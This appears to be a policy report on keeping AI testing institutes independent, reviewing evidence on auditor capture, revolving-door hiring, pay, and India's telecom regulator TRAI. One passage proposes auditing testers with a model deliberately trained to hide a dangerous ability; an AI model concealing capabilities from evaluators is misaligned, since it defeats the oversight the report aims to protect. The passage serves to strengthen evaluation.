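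This is good circumstantial evidence, though nobody assigned the garages to their locations at random or retested the exhaust. The fixed price may have made matters worse, because garages couldn't attract customers with discounts. Competition doesn't always have this effect. In a theoretical model, Thanassoulis (2022) finds that markets with many small firms can resist misconduct if firms respond to a new rival by finding a niche, or if the ethical dilemma provokes an emotional reaction.

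Regulation had not solved the problem in New York. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of garages, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Like the garages, which depended on repairs, a private AI auditor that charged a fixed fee for testing would still have a reason to be lenient if it hoped to sell the developer other services.

### Bond ratings

Companies that issue bonds often pay the agencies that rate those bonds. Duflo and colleagues summarise two studies of how this affects the ratings. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one that charged issuers and one that charged investors. The ratings differed more when the agency that charged issuers seemed to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams that judged complex bundles of debt at the same agency. The team that monitored existing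 ratings was more accurate than the more commercially minded team that issued them, and the difference between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

More competition did not help in the ratings market either. According to Bennett and colleagues, Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that ratings rose and became less informative after a third agency entered.

None of these studies randomised who paid. Two agencies can differ in their methods as well as their customers, and investors who already own a bond may also want it rated highly. The comparison within one agency is still useful for designing an AI institute, because both teams had the same employer. It suggests separating the staff who negotiate access with developers from those who judge the results.

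American reforms have mostly left the choice of auditor or rating agency with the client. A 2002 law put company auditors under new supervision, and limits on their side business followed. Three former heads of the securities regulator had recommended making companies change auditors regularly, but that recommendation was not adopted. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to agree to charge in advance. This weakens the link between a particular rating and its fee, but an issuer that dislikes a rating can still use another agency next time.

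### Fees and deadlines at the US drug regulator

Drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since 1992 to help fund its reviews. They can't take an application for the American market to a rival agency, so the FDA isn't tempted, as garages are, to be lenient to keep customers. But as part of the arrangement, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, the agency agreed to decide on 90 per cent of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs.

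The fees paid for more reviewers, and average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, a large benefit to patients waiting for useful drugs. However, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before their deadline were more likely to have safety problems later than drugs that received more time and scrutiny.

One explanation is that reviewers hurry to meet the deadline and miss things. Another is that they spend longest on doubtful drugs, which would have caused more trouble anyway. The comparison with drugs that took even longer makes the second explanation less convincing, because difficult cases should be common in that group too. FDA staff disputed the study's data in a letter to the journal that published it. Carpenter defended the finding, and he and other colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2012.

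Even if the link is causal, it is evidence against tight deadlines more than against fees. A legislature could impose the same deadline on an agency funded entirely from taxes, or charge fees without promising a quick decision. AI testers already face a similar deadline in the release date, which the developer can set. The UK institute had a few days with Claude Sonnet 4.5, far less than the FDA's ten months.

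### Should industry pay?

There is a reasonable case for industry funding. The companies that create the need for testing pay for it, and income can grow with the number of models to test. A body with its own income also depends less on ministers, which partly protects it from political capture. India's securities regulator, SEBI, also raises money through fees.

The main objection to charging companies for testing is that payment gives them influence. The evidence suggests this influence is strongest when a company can choose its tester or take future business elsewhere. In Italy, audits improved after mayors could no longer choose their auditors, even though mayors still set the pay within narrow national limits. Companies that pay fees can also ask for service in return, as the drug companies did, and an agency that promises to work quickly for them may start to treat them as its customers.

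None of these studies directly tests the obvious compromise, a compulsory industry levy paid into a common pool. The researchers raised the money for the Gujarat pool, and the plants did not pay into it. A levy seems likely to work if the law fixes the amount by a formula and no company can reduce its bill by complaining about a result. But a pool protects a tester less well when it has few contributors. If five developers fund a budget voluntarily and the largest pays 40 per cent, that developer can remove its share by withdrawing. No single plant in a pool of 473 would have had that power. Even with a compulsory levy, the few largest developers could easily organise to lobby for a lower rate.

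### From factories to AI models

The finding about choice is probably the one that applies best to AI. Even a few rivals can put pressure on testers to be lenient. In New York, the first nearby competitor had about three times the effect of an average one. If a developer can take its model to either the UK institute or the US centre, and both want to see it, each has a reason to be more lenient than the other. The developer would lose that leverage if governments agreed which institute would test each model, or if both tested it.

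Random assignment is harder to copy. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and Italy had thousands of auditors, but most countries with an AI institute have only one. An institute could draw its lead testers at random from its own staff or from partner institutes, but they would still share an employer or depend on the same developers. Newly assigned testers would also need time to learn how to work with a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year for auditors with a similar problem.

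Voluntary access is a bigger obstacle. Gujarat's plants were legally required to submit an audit, and the regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity if it did not. Even so, about 30 per cent of the plants in the experiment submitted nothing in a given year, some because they said the rule did not apply to them. The new system made audits more honest but made no significant difference to that share. Duflo and colleagues also found signs that, under the old system, especially dirty plants were less likely to submit an audit. Where AI testing is voluntary, the most worrying models could be missing from the record.

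The Gujarat team also had a good measure of the truth, because its engineers sampled the same pollutants at the same place and with the same technology as the auditors. AI testers have no comparable measure, since scores vary with elicitation. A second team that reran the same tests on the same version of a model could catch invented or selectively reported results. It would be worse at catching weak elicitation, since two teams that both gave up early would agree. Paying testers for agreement, as Gujarat did in the second year, might even discourage unusual methods that could reveal more.

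Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative that may suit AI better. Rahman (2012) proposed that whoever employs a monitor should sometimes secretly change the thing being monitored, to see whether the monitor reports the change. For an AI institute, this could mean giving testers a model deliberately trained to hide a dangerous ability. The people running the check would know about the ability, so they could measure how often testers found it and how much effort that took. The check would not show whether the same testers would report an unwelcome finding about a real developer's model, so the institute would still need outsiders to repeat some of its work.

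## Statistical studies of pay, turnover and jobs in the regulated industry

Even if companies could neither choose their testers nor withhold access, testers could still hope to work for them later. Economists have used patent files, court records, CVs and government payrolls to study the revolving door, the movement of staff between a public body and the industry it examines.

These studies have mostly tested two rival hypotheses. One is that officials go easy on firms that might hire them. The other is that officials work harder, because firms want to hire people who know the rules and have shown skill in applying them. Both could be true of the same person. A tester who hopes to join an AI developer might search hard for flaws to demonstrate skill, then word the report gently.

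### Patent examiners

The best evidence of favouritism comes from the US patent office. Most inventors apply through law firms, which like to hire former examiners and pay them much more. An examiner earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000 after two years, while a patent attorney can start at $160,000.

Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked about a million patent decisions to the examiners who made them and the firms that later hired those examiners. Examiners granted 63 per cent of applications overall, but their grant rates were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher for firms that later hired them. The lower figure comes from comparing decisions by the same examiner and adjusting for differences between firms. The patent office assigns applications almost at random within each specialist unit, so examiners could not simply pick easy ones from firms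 they liked.

Examiners were also more generous to firms that never hired them but were in the same postal district as the one that did, presumably because they had hoped to find a job there too. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners. Examiners who later left were also more generous to firms near their old universities, where they tended to end up working, while those who stayed at the patent office showed no such pattern. These findings suggest that the favouritism isn't explained just by examiners respecting a firm's work, and therefore both approving more of it and wanting to join the firm.

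The favoured patents seem to have been worse, since later patents cited them 21 to 27 per cent less often. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that a tacit understanding, without any explicit deal, would produce the same results. They also decline to recommend restrictions on examiners' later jobs. The prospect of a better job may attract talented people and make them work harder, and the data don't show whether that benefit outweighs the bias.

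### Lawyers and bank supervisors

*Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) found that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had tougher enforcement results the more their future law firms specialised in defending clients against the agency. The study covered 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounts between 1990 and 2007, about 31 per cent of whom later joined private law firms. Damages were 28 per cent higher in cases handled by lawyers who later joined a firm at the 75th percentile of specialisation than in cases handled by those who joined a typical firm. Criminal proceedings and charges against the chief executive were also about 7 per cent more likely.

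Good lawyers may win bigger penalties and get better job offers even if the prospect of an offer doesn't affect their work. deHaan and colleagues adjusted for education and experience, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out. They also found some signs of leniency, with weaker enforcement on a few measures when lawyers bound for specialist firms worked near senior officials in Washington or joined firms with many former SEC staff.

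The study's main limitation is that it starts after the SEC files charges, so it would miss a lawyer who helped a future employer's client by not bringing a case. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told The New York Times that the group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached litigation.

The evidence on bank regulators is less direct. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses about 34,000 online CVs of people who had worked for American bank regulators. More regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was strict, whereas fewer should have left if banks rewarded leniency with jobs. Lucca and colleagues think this fits the idea that regulators gain expertise that banks then pay for. But the study compares whole states and years, so it could miss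 favours to particular banks. It also can't show whether regulators make rules needlessly complex to raise the value of their expertise. An AI tester could similarly favour elaborate methods that only former testers can explain to a developer.

Shive and Forster, in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017), studied financial firms that hired former regulators as executives. In the quarter after a hire, firm-specific share-price volatility fell by about 7.5 per cent of its average. The firms also borrowed less. This suggests that they wanted help managing risk, perhaps because a regulator had told them to get it. Shive and Forster found little sign of lower fines in the two years before or after a hire. But they could see only public enforcement, so they conclude no more than that any exchange of favours is not flagrant.

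### Officials who turn down pay rises

Most of these studies can identify officials who use the revolving door only after they have left government. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) detects interest in outside jobs among officials who are still in government. American law bars senior officials from contacting their old agency on anyone's behalf for a year after they leave, but only if their base salary reaches a threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. Officials who want to keep the option of lobbying therefore have a reason to stay just below the threshold.

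In federal payrolls from 2004 to 2021, salaries at 33 agencies cluster just below the threshold. Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate that 49 per cent of staff at those agencies respond to the incentive, giving up about $6,400 a year on average. The SEC was exempt from the rule until 2013, and clustering appeared there only after the exemption ended. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* found that congressional staff also kept their pay below the threshold for a similar ban.

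The end of the SEC's exemption also let researchers test how outside jobs affect officials' work. Lawyers above the threshold now had worse prospects outside government, and they increased their enforcement activity. This supports the first hypothesis, that the hope of a job makes officials lenient. DeHaan and colleagues found evidence for the second hypothesis at the same agency.

### Why the answers differ

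The two SEC results can both be right, because the studies measured different parts of the job. deHaan and colleagues measured how hard lawyers fought after a case became public, when defence firms could see and admire their skill. Kalmenovitz and colleagues measured how much enforcement SEC lawyers undertook, which includes decisions that outsiders rarely see. An ambitious lawyer could fight hard in court and still be slow to open a new case.

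Visibility may also explain the patent results. The letter that tells a law firm about a decision includes the examiner's name, so the firm, a possible future employer, knows who made a decision it likes. The examiner's supervisor is busy and usually approves the decision without much scrutiny, so a lenient decision attracts little attention from anyone else.

The effect of the revolving door also depends on why employers hire former officials. A defence law firm wants a lawyer who can win, and a lenient record would be poor evidence of that. Other employers may want connections. *How Firms, Bureaucrats, and Ministries Benefit from the Revolving Door* (2026) reports that in Japan, senior officials from elite economic ministries are especially likely to join for-profit firms, and that they bring those firms returns. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context*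 (2025) reports that the research literature reaches different conclusions for different agencies and roles.

AI testing combines both kinds of work. Developers want to hire people who are good at breaking models, so testers have a career reason to find and publish spectacular flaws. Leniency is harder to detect in less visible work, such as choosing which risks to examine, when to stop trying, and how to describe an ambiguous result. There are also far fewer leading AI developers than patent law firms. If testers are lenient to prospective employers as well as actual ones, as patent examiners were, their leniency could affect nearly every important test.

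Nobody has studied whether AI testers' findings are related to where the testers later work. With so few testers and published reports, such a study would be unlikely to show anything yet.

### What makes experts join and stay

Bank regulators have found it increasingly hard to keep staff. Lucca and colleagues found that 88 per cent of those who started in 1988 stayed in regulation for at least three years, compared with 64 per cent of those who started two decades later, and that the most educated left soonest.

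Raising pay is the obvious response, but it might attract people who care mainly about money. A randomised experiment in Mexico tested this in 2011, when a government programme was hiring 350 community development agents. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2012), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, arranged for 65 recruitment sites to advertise a monthly wage of 5,000 pesos and 41 sites to advertise 3,750. J-PAL's *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees* gives the results:

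- Applicants at the high-wage sites scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on an IQ test and had earned 22 per cent more in their previous jobs.
- They scored slightly higher on a measure of motivation for public service, by 0.09 standard deviations.
- The higher wage raised the share of people who accepted a job offer from 42.9 to 58 per cent.

The experiment did not test whether the better applicants did better work or stayed longer. Both wages were quite good by local standards, whereas an AI institute may have to compete with employers that can pay several times as much. Still, the experiment does not support the worry that raising pay drives away dedicated people.

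Politics can also make experts leave. In *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government* (2016), Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis examined the records of 3.5 million American civil servants from 1988 to 2011, excluding political appointees. In the first year of a new presidency, the share of the most senior group who left rose by 1.6 percentage points, or 21 per cent, which is about 110 extra departures. The increase was only 0.2 points among supervisors, and the effect was small at lower levels. Departures rose more in agencies whose mission clashed with the new president's views, and employees were less likely to leave when the president's annual address mentioned their agency's subject. This fits Gailmard and Patty's theory that experts stay for influence as well as pay.

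Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, studied a later period, 1997 to 2019, and found political cycles among appointees but none in the civil service. Bolton and colleagues also found a stable workforce below the top, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. Turnover at the top may matter most for an AI institute, because a few senior people negotiate access and decide what to publish. The US centre lost directors in 2026 far faster than the average rates in these studies.

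### Pay and careers at the AI institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute partly avoids the civil service pay scale by adding a "technical talent allowance" to the base salary of technical staff. IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, a copy of one of the institute's 2025 adverts, offers £65,000 to £75,000 at Level 3, of which £35,720 is base salary and the rest, about half, is the allowance. Another copied advert, AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist, Open Source Technical Safeguards*, lists £115,000 without a breakdown.

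This is good pay for public research. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised a one-year post at £45,505 to £51,241 and, in 2026, a two-year post at £70,179 to £85,000. The leading AI companies pay far more. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI advertised many research jobs in San Francisco at over $300,000 a year, not counting shares. At $300,000 each, 33 salaries would use up the US centre's entire $10 million budget, leaving nothing for computers.

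Salaries are only part of the comparison. Developers can offer shares worth more than the salary, and an institute can offer access to secret information and some influence over policy. The best measure of whether an institute pays enough would be the proportion of good candidates who turn it down for a developer, which can't be worked out from job adverts.

The UK institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. Security vetting can still keep newcomers out of some roles, because the most demanding clearance usually requires at least ten years' residence in the UK. *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026) reports that the US centre recruits through ordinary federal hiring, guest researcher arrangements and work with nonprofits. Guests and nonprofit partners may provide skills the centre can't afford to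 hire, but somebody else may be paying them, so the centre needs to know who their funders are.

There is no meaningful figure yet for how long AI testers typically stay. Even the oldest institutes are so new that an average would mostly count people who have not yet left. A better measure would be the share of each year's recruits who remain after two years, which an institute could publish with very little work.

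People have moved in both directions between AI companies and government evaluation bodies. Jade Leung worked at OpenAI before joining the UK institute, and became its vice-chair in September 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US centre, joined Anthropic in 2025. The Revolving Door Project (2026), a campaign group, tracks AI companies that have hired senior officials from the Biden administration. A list of people who moved cannot show whether the prospect of a job affected their work, because it has no comparison group of people who stayed.

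### Restrictions, loans and higher pay

A cooling-off period bars former officials from certain jobs or contacts for a set time. Kalmenovitz and colleagues used a model to estimate the effects of changing the American ban on contact, which lasts one year. Extending it to two years would reduce leniency by 0.5 per cent and the supply of people willing to work in government by 0.13 per cent. Abolishing it would raise leniency by 1.7 per cent and recruitment by 0.2 per cent. The effects are small partly because officials can avoid the ban by keeping their salaries down, and partly because officials under the ban can still advise a new employer behind the scenes.

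An AI institute could close the salary loophole by applying a ban on contact to all its testers. This would probably deter few recruits, since developers mainly want testers for their technical skill. A ban on working for developers at all would be much more harmful, because a tester who spent a year away from the newest models would fall behind, and many good candidates would refuse the job. According to Chicago Booth's *How "Revolving Doors" between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight*, Lucca and colleagues warn that limits on movement could make it even harder for bank regulators to recruit and keep talented people. Neither ban would stop former testers from using what they know about an institute's confidential tests. To prevent that, the institute would need to impose a duty of secrecy and replace the tests regularly.

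Cooling-off rules usually concern people who leave, but new recruits can also be biased. McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* describes a study by Kubic, Silva and Toynbee (2026) of SEC staff who review companies' accounts. Reviewers who had worked for a big accounting firm were less likely to spot errors in accounts their former firm had audited, even though they had nothing to gain. The bias took several years to fade, longer than the one or two years cooling-off rules typically cover. deHaan and colleagues had found no such difference among SEC trial lawyers who came from private firms, though their sample was small.

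It therefore seems sensible to stop new testers from judging their former employer's models for a few years. The drawback is that they often understand those models best. If four members of a team of twelve came from the same developer, a third of the team could not judge that developer's models. They could still explain how the developer's systems work, as long as others score the results.

Fixed terms bring in people with recent skills and can protect a director if the law forbids early dismissal. But they put staff on the job market at a known date, when a developer may be the obvious next employer. If a tester needs six months to learn the job, that takes up a quarter of a two-year term.

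Secondments, in which another employer lends its staff for a time, can provide scarce skills quickly. But the lender usually controls the person's next promotion, so the person has a reason to please it, just as an auditor has a reason to please a client that decides whether to reappoint it. A researcher on loan from a developer should not judge that developer's models or its rivals' models. Universities are safer lenders if they do not depend heavily on a developer's money. Civil servants on loan from a ministry, an arrangement called deputation in India, have a similar reason to please the government.

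Higher pay makes recruitment easier and doesn't restrict anyone's later career. It also narrows the gap with industry, so testers have less to gain from pleasing a developer. However, it costs more, and colleagues on ordinary pay scales are likely to resent it. It can also make staff more dependent on ministers. If a ministry could withdraw an allowance worth half of a tester's pay, it could pressure the whole technical staff without dismissing anyone, so the allowance should be part of the employment contract or set by law.

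## The record of India's telecom regulator, TRAI

Unlike the UK institute, the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) is established by statute. Parliament created it in 1997, when private companies were starting to compete with state-owned ones. According to the Centre for Internet & Society, the government had earlier proposed a regulator without its own statute, but Parliament dropped the idea. The government made telecom policy, issued the licences and owned some of the largest phone companies, so private operators had good reason to want a regulator that ministers could not overrule. TRAI's history since then is a useful test of how much independence a statute can provide in practice.

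### The government replaces the referee

The 1997 Act did not make clear whether TRAI could bind the government as well as the companies. In 1998 the Delhi High Court ruled that the telecom department could issue licences without first asking for TRAI's recommendation. In January 2000 the same court set aside TRAI's plan to make callers pay for calls to mobile phones, because TRAI had no power to rewrite the revenue terms in existing licences.

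On 24 January 2000 the government changed the law by emergency decree while Parliament was not in session. The Gazette of India's *Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (Amendment) Ordinance* (2000) gives only the standard justification that circumstances required "immediate action". Parliament passed a permanent version in March. Under the Gazette of India's *Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (Amendment) Act* (2000), the chair and every other member lost their posts and could receive at most three months' pay in compensation. The Act also made them eligible for reappointment, so the government could choose which of them to bring back.

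The timing suggests that the government wanted to get rid of an authority that had fought it in court, but the government also had a real problem to solve, because it was unclear who decided what. The amendment reversed part of TRAI's defeat by letting it set the terms on which networks connect, whatever the older licences said. It also required the government to seek TRAI's advice before issuing new licences.

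The same Act moved disputes from TRAI to a new court-like body, the Telecom Disputes Settlement and Appellate Tribunal (TDSAT), which also hears appeals against TRAI's decisions. A good argument for this separation, made in *Regulation in India* (Jaitly and Shah, 2026), is that the people who investigate a company should not also judge it.

However, the Act protected the tribunal that settles disputes much better than the regulator that advises ministers, so Parliament evidently knew how to write strong protections. The government must consult the Chief Justice of India when selecting TDSAT's members, and cannot cut their pay after appointing them. It needs a Supreme Court finding to remove one for abuse of office or a conflict of interest, whereas a TRAI member accused of the same things is entitled only to a hearing.

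### How a minister used TRAI's advice selectively

TRAI can make binding rules on matters such as service quality, but it can only advise on licensing. It has 60 days to respond when the government asks about a new licence. If the government is inclined to reject the advice, it must send it back to TRAI, which has 15 days to reconsider. The government then decides, and the 2000 Act does not require it to publish its reasons.

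The weakness of this arrangement became clear when the telecom department allocated 2G spectrum, the radio frequencies that mobile networks then used. In August 2007 TRAI recommended no limit on the number of licences. It did not recommend an auction, and its advice left the entry fee at its 2001 level.

India's public auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), reported in *Issue of Licences and Allocation of 2G Spectrum* (2010) that the department announced in September 2007 that it would accept applications only until 1 October, then considered only those received by 25 September. This in effect limited the number of companies, which TRAI had advised against. In November the prime minister suggested an auction. The telecom minister, A. Raja, replied the same day that TRAI and the Telecom Commission, a body that included other ministries, had considered an auction and not recommended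 one. But the department had not shown TRAI's 2007 advice to the full commission. Raja had relied on the part of the advice that kept the price low and disregarded the part that would have let in more companies.

The department issued 120 licences on a single day in January 2008. The CAG found that 85 of the 122 licences issued that year went to companies that did not meet the basic conditions. The Hindu's *Raja threw public interest to the winds* quotes the Supreme Court's finding that three applicants later transferred shares worth about 245 billion rupees to foreign companies. The CAG concluded that the department had not followed TRAI's recommendations "in spirit", and in a passage The Hindu quotes, it called TRAI a "hapless spectator".

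The Supreme Court was harder on TRAI in *Centre for Public Interest Litigation v. Union of India* (2012), where it considered whether TRAI's advice had itself contradicted a 2003 cabinet decision. The campaigners who brought the case pointed out that TRAI had favoured bidding for an earlier mobile licence and for 3G spectrum. TRAI's lawyer replied that it had urged the department to take a comprehensive decision on spectrum, and that the department had issued licences without working out how much was available. The companies' lawyers cited TRAI's advice to defend their licences. The Court held that the advice was flawed and had given the minister a pretext. It cancelled the licences and, according to TRAI's later recommendations on the auction, told TRAI to advise again.

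A criminal court acquitted Raja and the other defendants of corruption in 2017, so the case does not prove that anyone was bribed. But it does show that a minister can make use of an adviser without altering its advice. The same could happen to an AI institute if a minister quoted only the reassuring parts of a test report. Publishing the whole report would help outsiders notice, but it might not stop the minister. TRAI's advice was public in 2007, but the Court did not cancel the licences until more than four years later.

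### Money, staff and members

TRAI depends mainly on a government grant that Parliament approves as part of the telecom department's budget, and its power to levy fees has not given it an independent income. Jaitly and Shah put its spending at about 2 billion rupees a year, or roughly $20 million, and its staff at about 300. They recommend that regulators have financial autonomy, with fees set by a clear and reasonable schedule. There is no well-known case of the department cutting TRAI's grant to punish unwelcome advice, so the evidence that this funding has distorted TRAI's work is weak. But a threat to cut the budget could influence TRAI without leaving a public record.

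Many of TRAI's staff have come on deputation, meaning on loan for a few years, mostly from the telecom department and other parts of government. This quickly gave the new regulator people who understood telephone networks, but it also meant that some of them were assessing proposals from a department they expected to return to. Nobody seems to have tested statistically whether deputed staff were more lenient toward the department, and TRAI has often disagreed with the department in public.

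Deputation also makes it hard to build expertise, since an officer who leaves after three years takes the experience along. TRAI has had limited means to compete for permanent specialists. Until 2000 it could set its staff's pay through its own regulations, but the amendment gave that power to the government. Jaitly and Shah think that regulators need freedom from ordinary government personnel rules to attract technical experts. An AI institute would need that freedom even more, because AI developers pay so well.

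The rules for members favour senior officials near the end of their careers. Under the 2000 Act, a government servant qualifies only after three years in one of the top ranks. Members serve for up to three years and must leave at 65. The first chair after the 2000 replacement was a banker from the state-owned State Bank of India, and later chairs have been senior government officials. Such officials know how ministries work and can get them to listen, but they have also spent decades in the institution they now have to contradict. The *Telecom Regulatory Authority of India Act* (Parliament of India, 1997) requires the government to check candidates for financial or other interests that might bias them before appointing them. This check is unlikely to detect loyalty to a former employer or the hope of another government job.

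The original law addressed that hope by making former members ineligible for any further government employment. In May 2014 the new prime minister, Narendra Modi, wanted Nripendra Misra, who had chaired TRAI from 2006 to 2009, as his principal secretary. The government changed the law by ordinance within days of taking office, and Parliament later approved the change. Former members now need the government's permission to take a government job only during their first two years after leaving TRAI.

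Misra had left TRAI five years earlier and had served under a different governing party, so this job is very unlikely to have influenced his decisions there. The effect on his successors is more worrying. A chair who wants another post soon after leaving now needs a favour from the government that TRAI advises. R.S. Sharma left TRAI in September 2020 and became head of the National Health Authority early the next year. His move shows that a quick return to government is a real prospect, though not that he had been lenient at TRAI. A cooling-off rule that the government can waive gives little protection against political capture.

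The Telecommunications Act 2023 widened the pool of candidates by allowing people from outside government to become chair after 30 years of professional experience, or members after 25, if they have also held senior company posts. This could bring in badly needed technical knowledge, but also people with close ties to the operators. The Act kept the government's duty to seek TRAI's advice on licences, which an earlier draft would have removed. It also made auctions the normal way to assign spectrum, with exceptions such as satellite services, which leaves ministers less room to repeat what happened in 2008.

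TRAI therefore remains an adviser on licensing in 2026, and the government still appoints its board and funds it through a grant. It can still disagree with the government. In December 2025 it stood by most of its advice on charges for satellite spectrum after the department asked it to reconsider.

### Testing the networks

Measuring service quality is the part of TRAI's work closest to AI testing, and TRAI has much stronger rights of access for this work than most AI institutes have. *Cellular Operators Association of India v. Telecom Regulatory Authority of India* (Nariman, 2016) reproduces the clause in operators' licences that lets TRAI or the government test a network before its commercial launch and at any time afterwards. The operator must let the testers in and provide instruments and other support. Operators must also keep records of faults and hand them over on request.

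This is a form of compulsory pre-deployment access, and it comes from the licence each company signed. A government could get similar access to AI models without a new AI law by requiring it in contracts to buy AI services, but this would cover only developers that wanted to sell to the government.

TRAI also commissions drive tests, in which testers travel through cities and along highways with phones, making calls and measuring data speeds on each network. It publishes the results by operator. These tests need no special cooperation from the operators because the testers use the networks much as customers do, and a rival or a newspaper could repeat them. An AI institute can test a publicly available model in the same way, but not one the company hasn't released.

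Even a simple measurement like the rate of dropped calls can mislead. TRAI's 2009 rules allowed operators to drop up to 2 per cent of calls, averaged over a month. Suppose a network has 100 towers with equal traffic, of which 90 drop 1 per cent of calls and ten drop 11 per cent. The average is 2 per cent, so the network passes, although customers near those ten towers get very poor service. In 2017 TRAI replaced the average with a stricter test based on how many of an operator's cells met the limit and on how many days. AI testers face the same choice when they decide whether to report a model's average or worst performance.

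By 2015 customers were complaining loudly about dropped calls, while nearly all the operators could show that they met the 2 per cent limit. The fines for exceeding it were small. Even after TRAI raised them that October, the maximum for a repeated breach was 200,000 rupees per measure, then about $3,000. TRAI decided that from January 2016 operators would have to credit callers one rupee for each dropped call, up to three a day.

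The operators sued, arguing that many dropped calls were beyond their control, partly because local authorities had closed towers, and that TRAI was punishing companies that had met its own standard. The Delhi High Court upheld the rule, but the Supreme Court struck it down in May 2016. In *Relief for telcos, SC strikes down Trai's penalty on call drops*, Taneja and Anthony quote the judges as calling the rule "arbitrary, unreasonable and non-transparent".

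Some of the most damaging evidence came from TRAI itself. Four weeks after making the rule, it published a technical paper that attributed 36.9 per cent of dropped calls to customers, although the rule assumed that the operator was always at fault. The paper also reported that only three of twelve licensees failed to meet the 2 per cent limit, and that two of the three were the state-owned company BSNL. TRAI acted as an honest tester should by publishing findings that were awkward for both its owner, the government, and its own policy.

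The judges also objected that TRAI had not explained why it chose one rupee, or three calls, or why only the caller should be paid. They noted that Parliament had charged TRAI in 2000 with protecting both service providers and consumers and promoting the sector's orderly growth. A rule that helped consumers at the expense of operators who had met the standard upset that balance and so exceeded TRAI's powers. A legislature setting up an AI institute should therefore be careful about making the growth of the AI industry one of the institute's duties, since a developer could use that duty against the institute in court.

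The judgment struck down the penalty but left TRAI's right to test networks and publish results intact. An evaluator that only reports what it finds gives companies less to sue over, though it still has to be able to defend its methods.

### Growing beyond telecoms

The 2000 Act let the government add broadcasting to TRAI's responsibilities by a simple notification, and in 2004 it did so. TRAI began regulating the price of cable television as well as phone networks. This was a reasonable extension, since both industries depend on networks and spectrum. TRAI then moved further from its original role on its own initiative. In 2018 it made recommendations on data privacy in telecoms, and in 2022 it proposed a national council to oversee the digitisation and sale of data.

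TRAI's boldest proposal was a regulator covering AI in every sector, which it called for in *Recommendations on Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Big Data in Telecommunication Sector* (2023). The telecom department had asked in June 2019 how AI and big data could improve service quality, spectrum management and network security. TRAI reasoned that AI affects the whole economy, so separate rules for telecoms would make little sense. It named the regulator the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority of India and suggested giving the work to TRAI itself, to avoid the confusion of too many authorities.

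The proposal listed 25 functions for the authority, from writing binding rules on responsible AI to raising public awareness and helping the government monetise data. Testing was a small part of this. The authority would work with standards bodies to accredit laboratories that test AI products, and might run "sandboxes" where companies could try out their systems under supervision. An advisory body would have six seats for government departments, four for industry, two for academic researchers and a few for other experts. The proposal did not include a team to test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.

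The government did not take up the offer, and the IndiaAI Safety Institute, announced in 2025, is under another ministry. There is also no good evidence that TRAI's wider interests harmed its telecom work, so at most, mission creep nearly happened here. But the episode shows that pressure to expand can come from inside a body as well as from ministers. Jaitly and Shah warn that regulators with broad mandates tend to expand into areas unrelated to the problem they were set up to solve, and recommend narrow objectives that outsiders can measure.

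### The case for TRAI

TRAI's defenders can point to its openness. Before making a decision, it normally publishes a consultation paper, invites comments and then responses to those comments, and holds an open meeting. It also publishes its reasons. This is partly a legal duty. Zaveri and Parsheera note that the law specifically requires transparency of TRAI, but not of SEBI or the central bank.

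Consultation has helped TRAI resist powerful companies. In 2015 and 2016 it considered whether mobile operators could charge different prices for different online content. Facebook campaigned hard for its Free Basics service, which gave free access to a limited set of websites. Opponents organised too, and TRAI received more than a million messages. In February 2016 it banned such pricing, which ended Free Basics in India. TRAI had little formal independence, and the large public audience probably made it easier to rule against one of the world's richest companies. This fits Carpenter's theory that an agency can gain autonomy through its reputation and supporters.

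TRAI's consultations vary in quality. The dropped-calls paper drew comments from 518 individual consumers, along with the operators and a few organisations, but TRAI allowed less than three weeks for first comments. The AI proposal, which would have affected the whole economy, drew only 22 respondents. The Supreme Court accepted that TRAI had consulted properly on dropped calls but found that it had not given a reasoned answer to the operators' main argument. Zaveri and Parsheera criticise the judgment for taking a narrow view of transparency, and want a single law setting standards for all Indian regulators.

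An AI institute could adopt much of this without new powers. It could consult on its test methods, publish the developer's objections to a report, and answer them point by point. But it could not publish every detail, and it would often have much less time than TRAI.

### What one regulator's history can prove

TRAI's experience shows that a statute alone is not enough to protect a body's members or ensure that ministers use its advice fairly. The government changed TRAI's law by ordinance in 2000 and again in 2014, and Parliament approved the changes each time.

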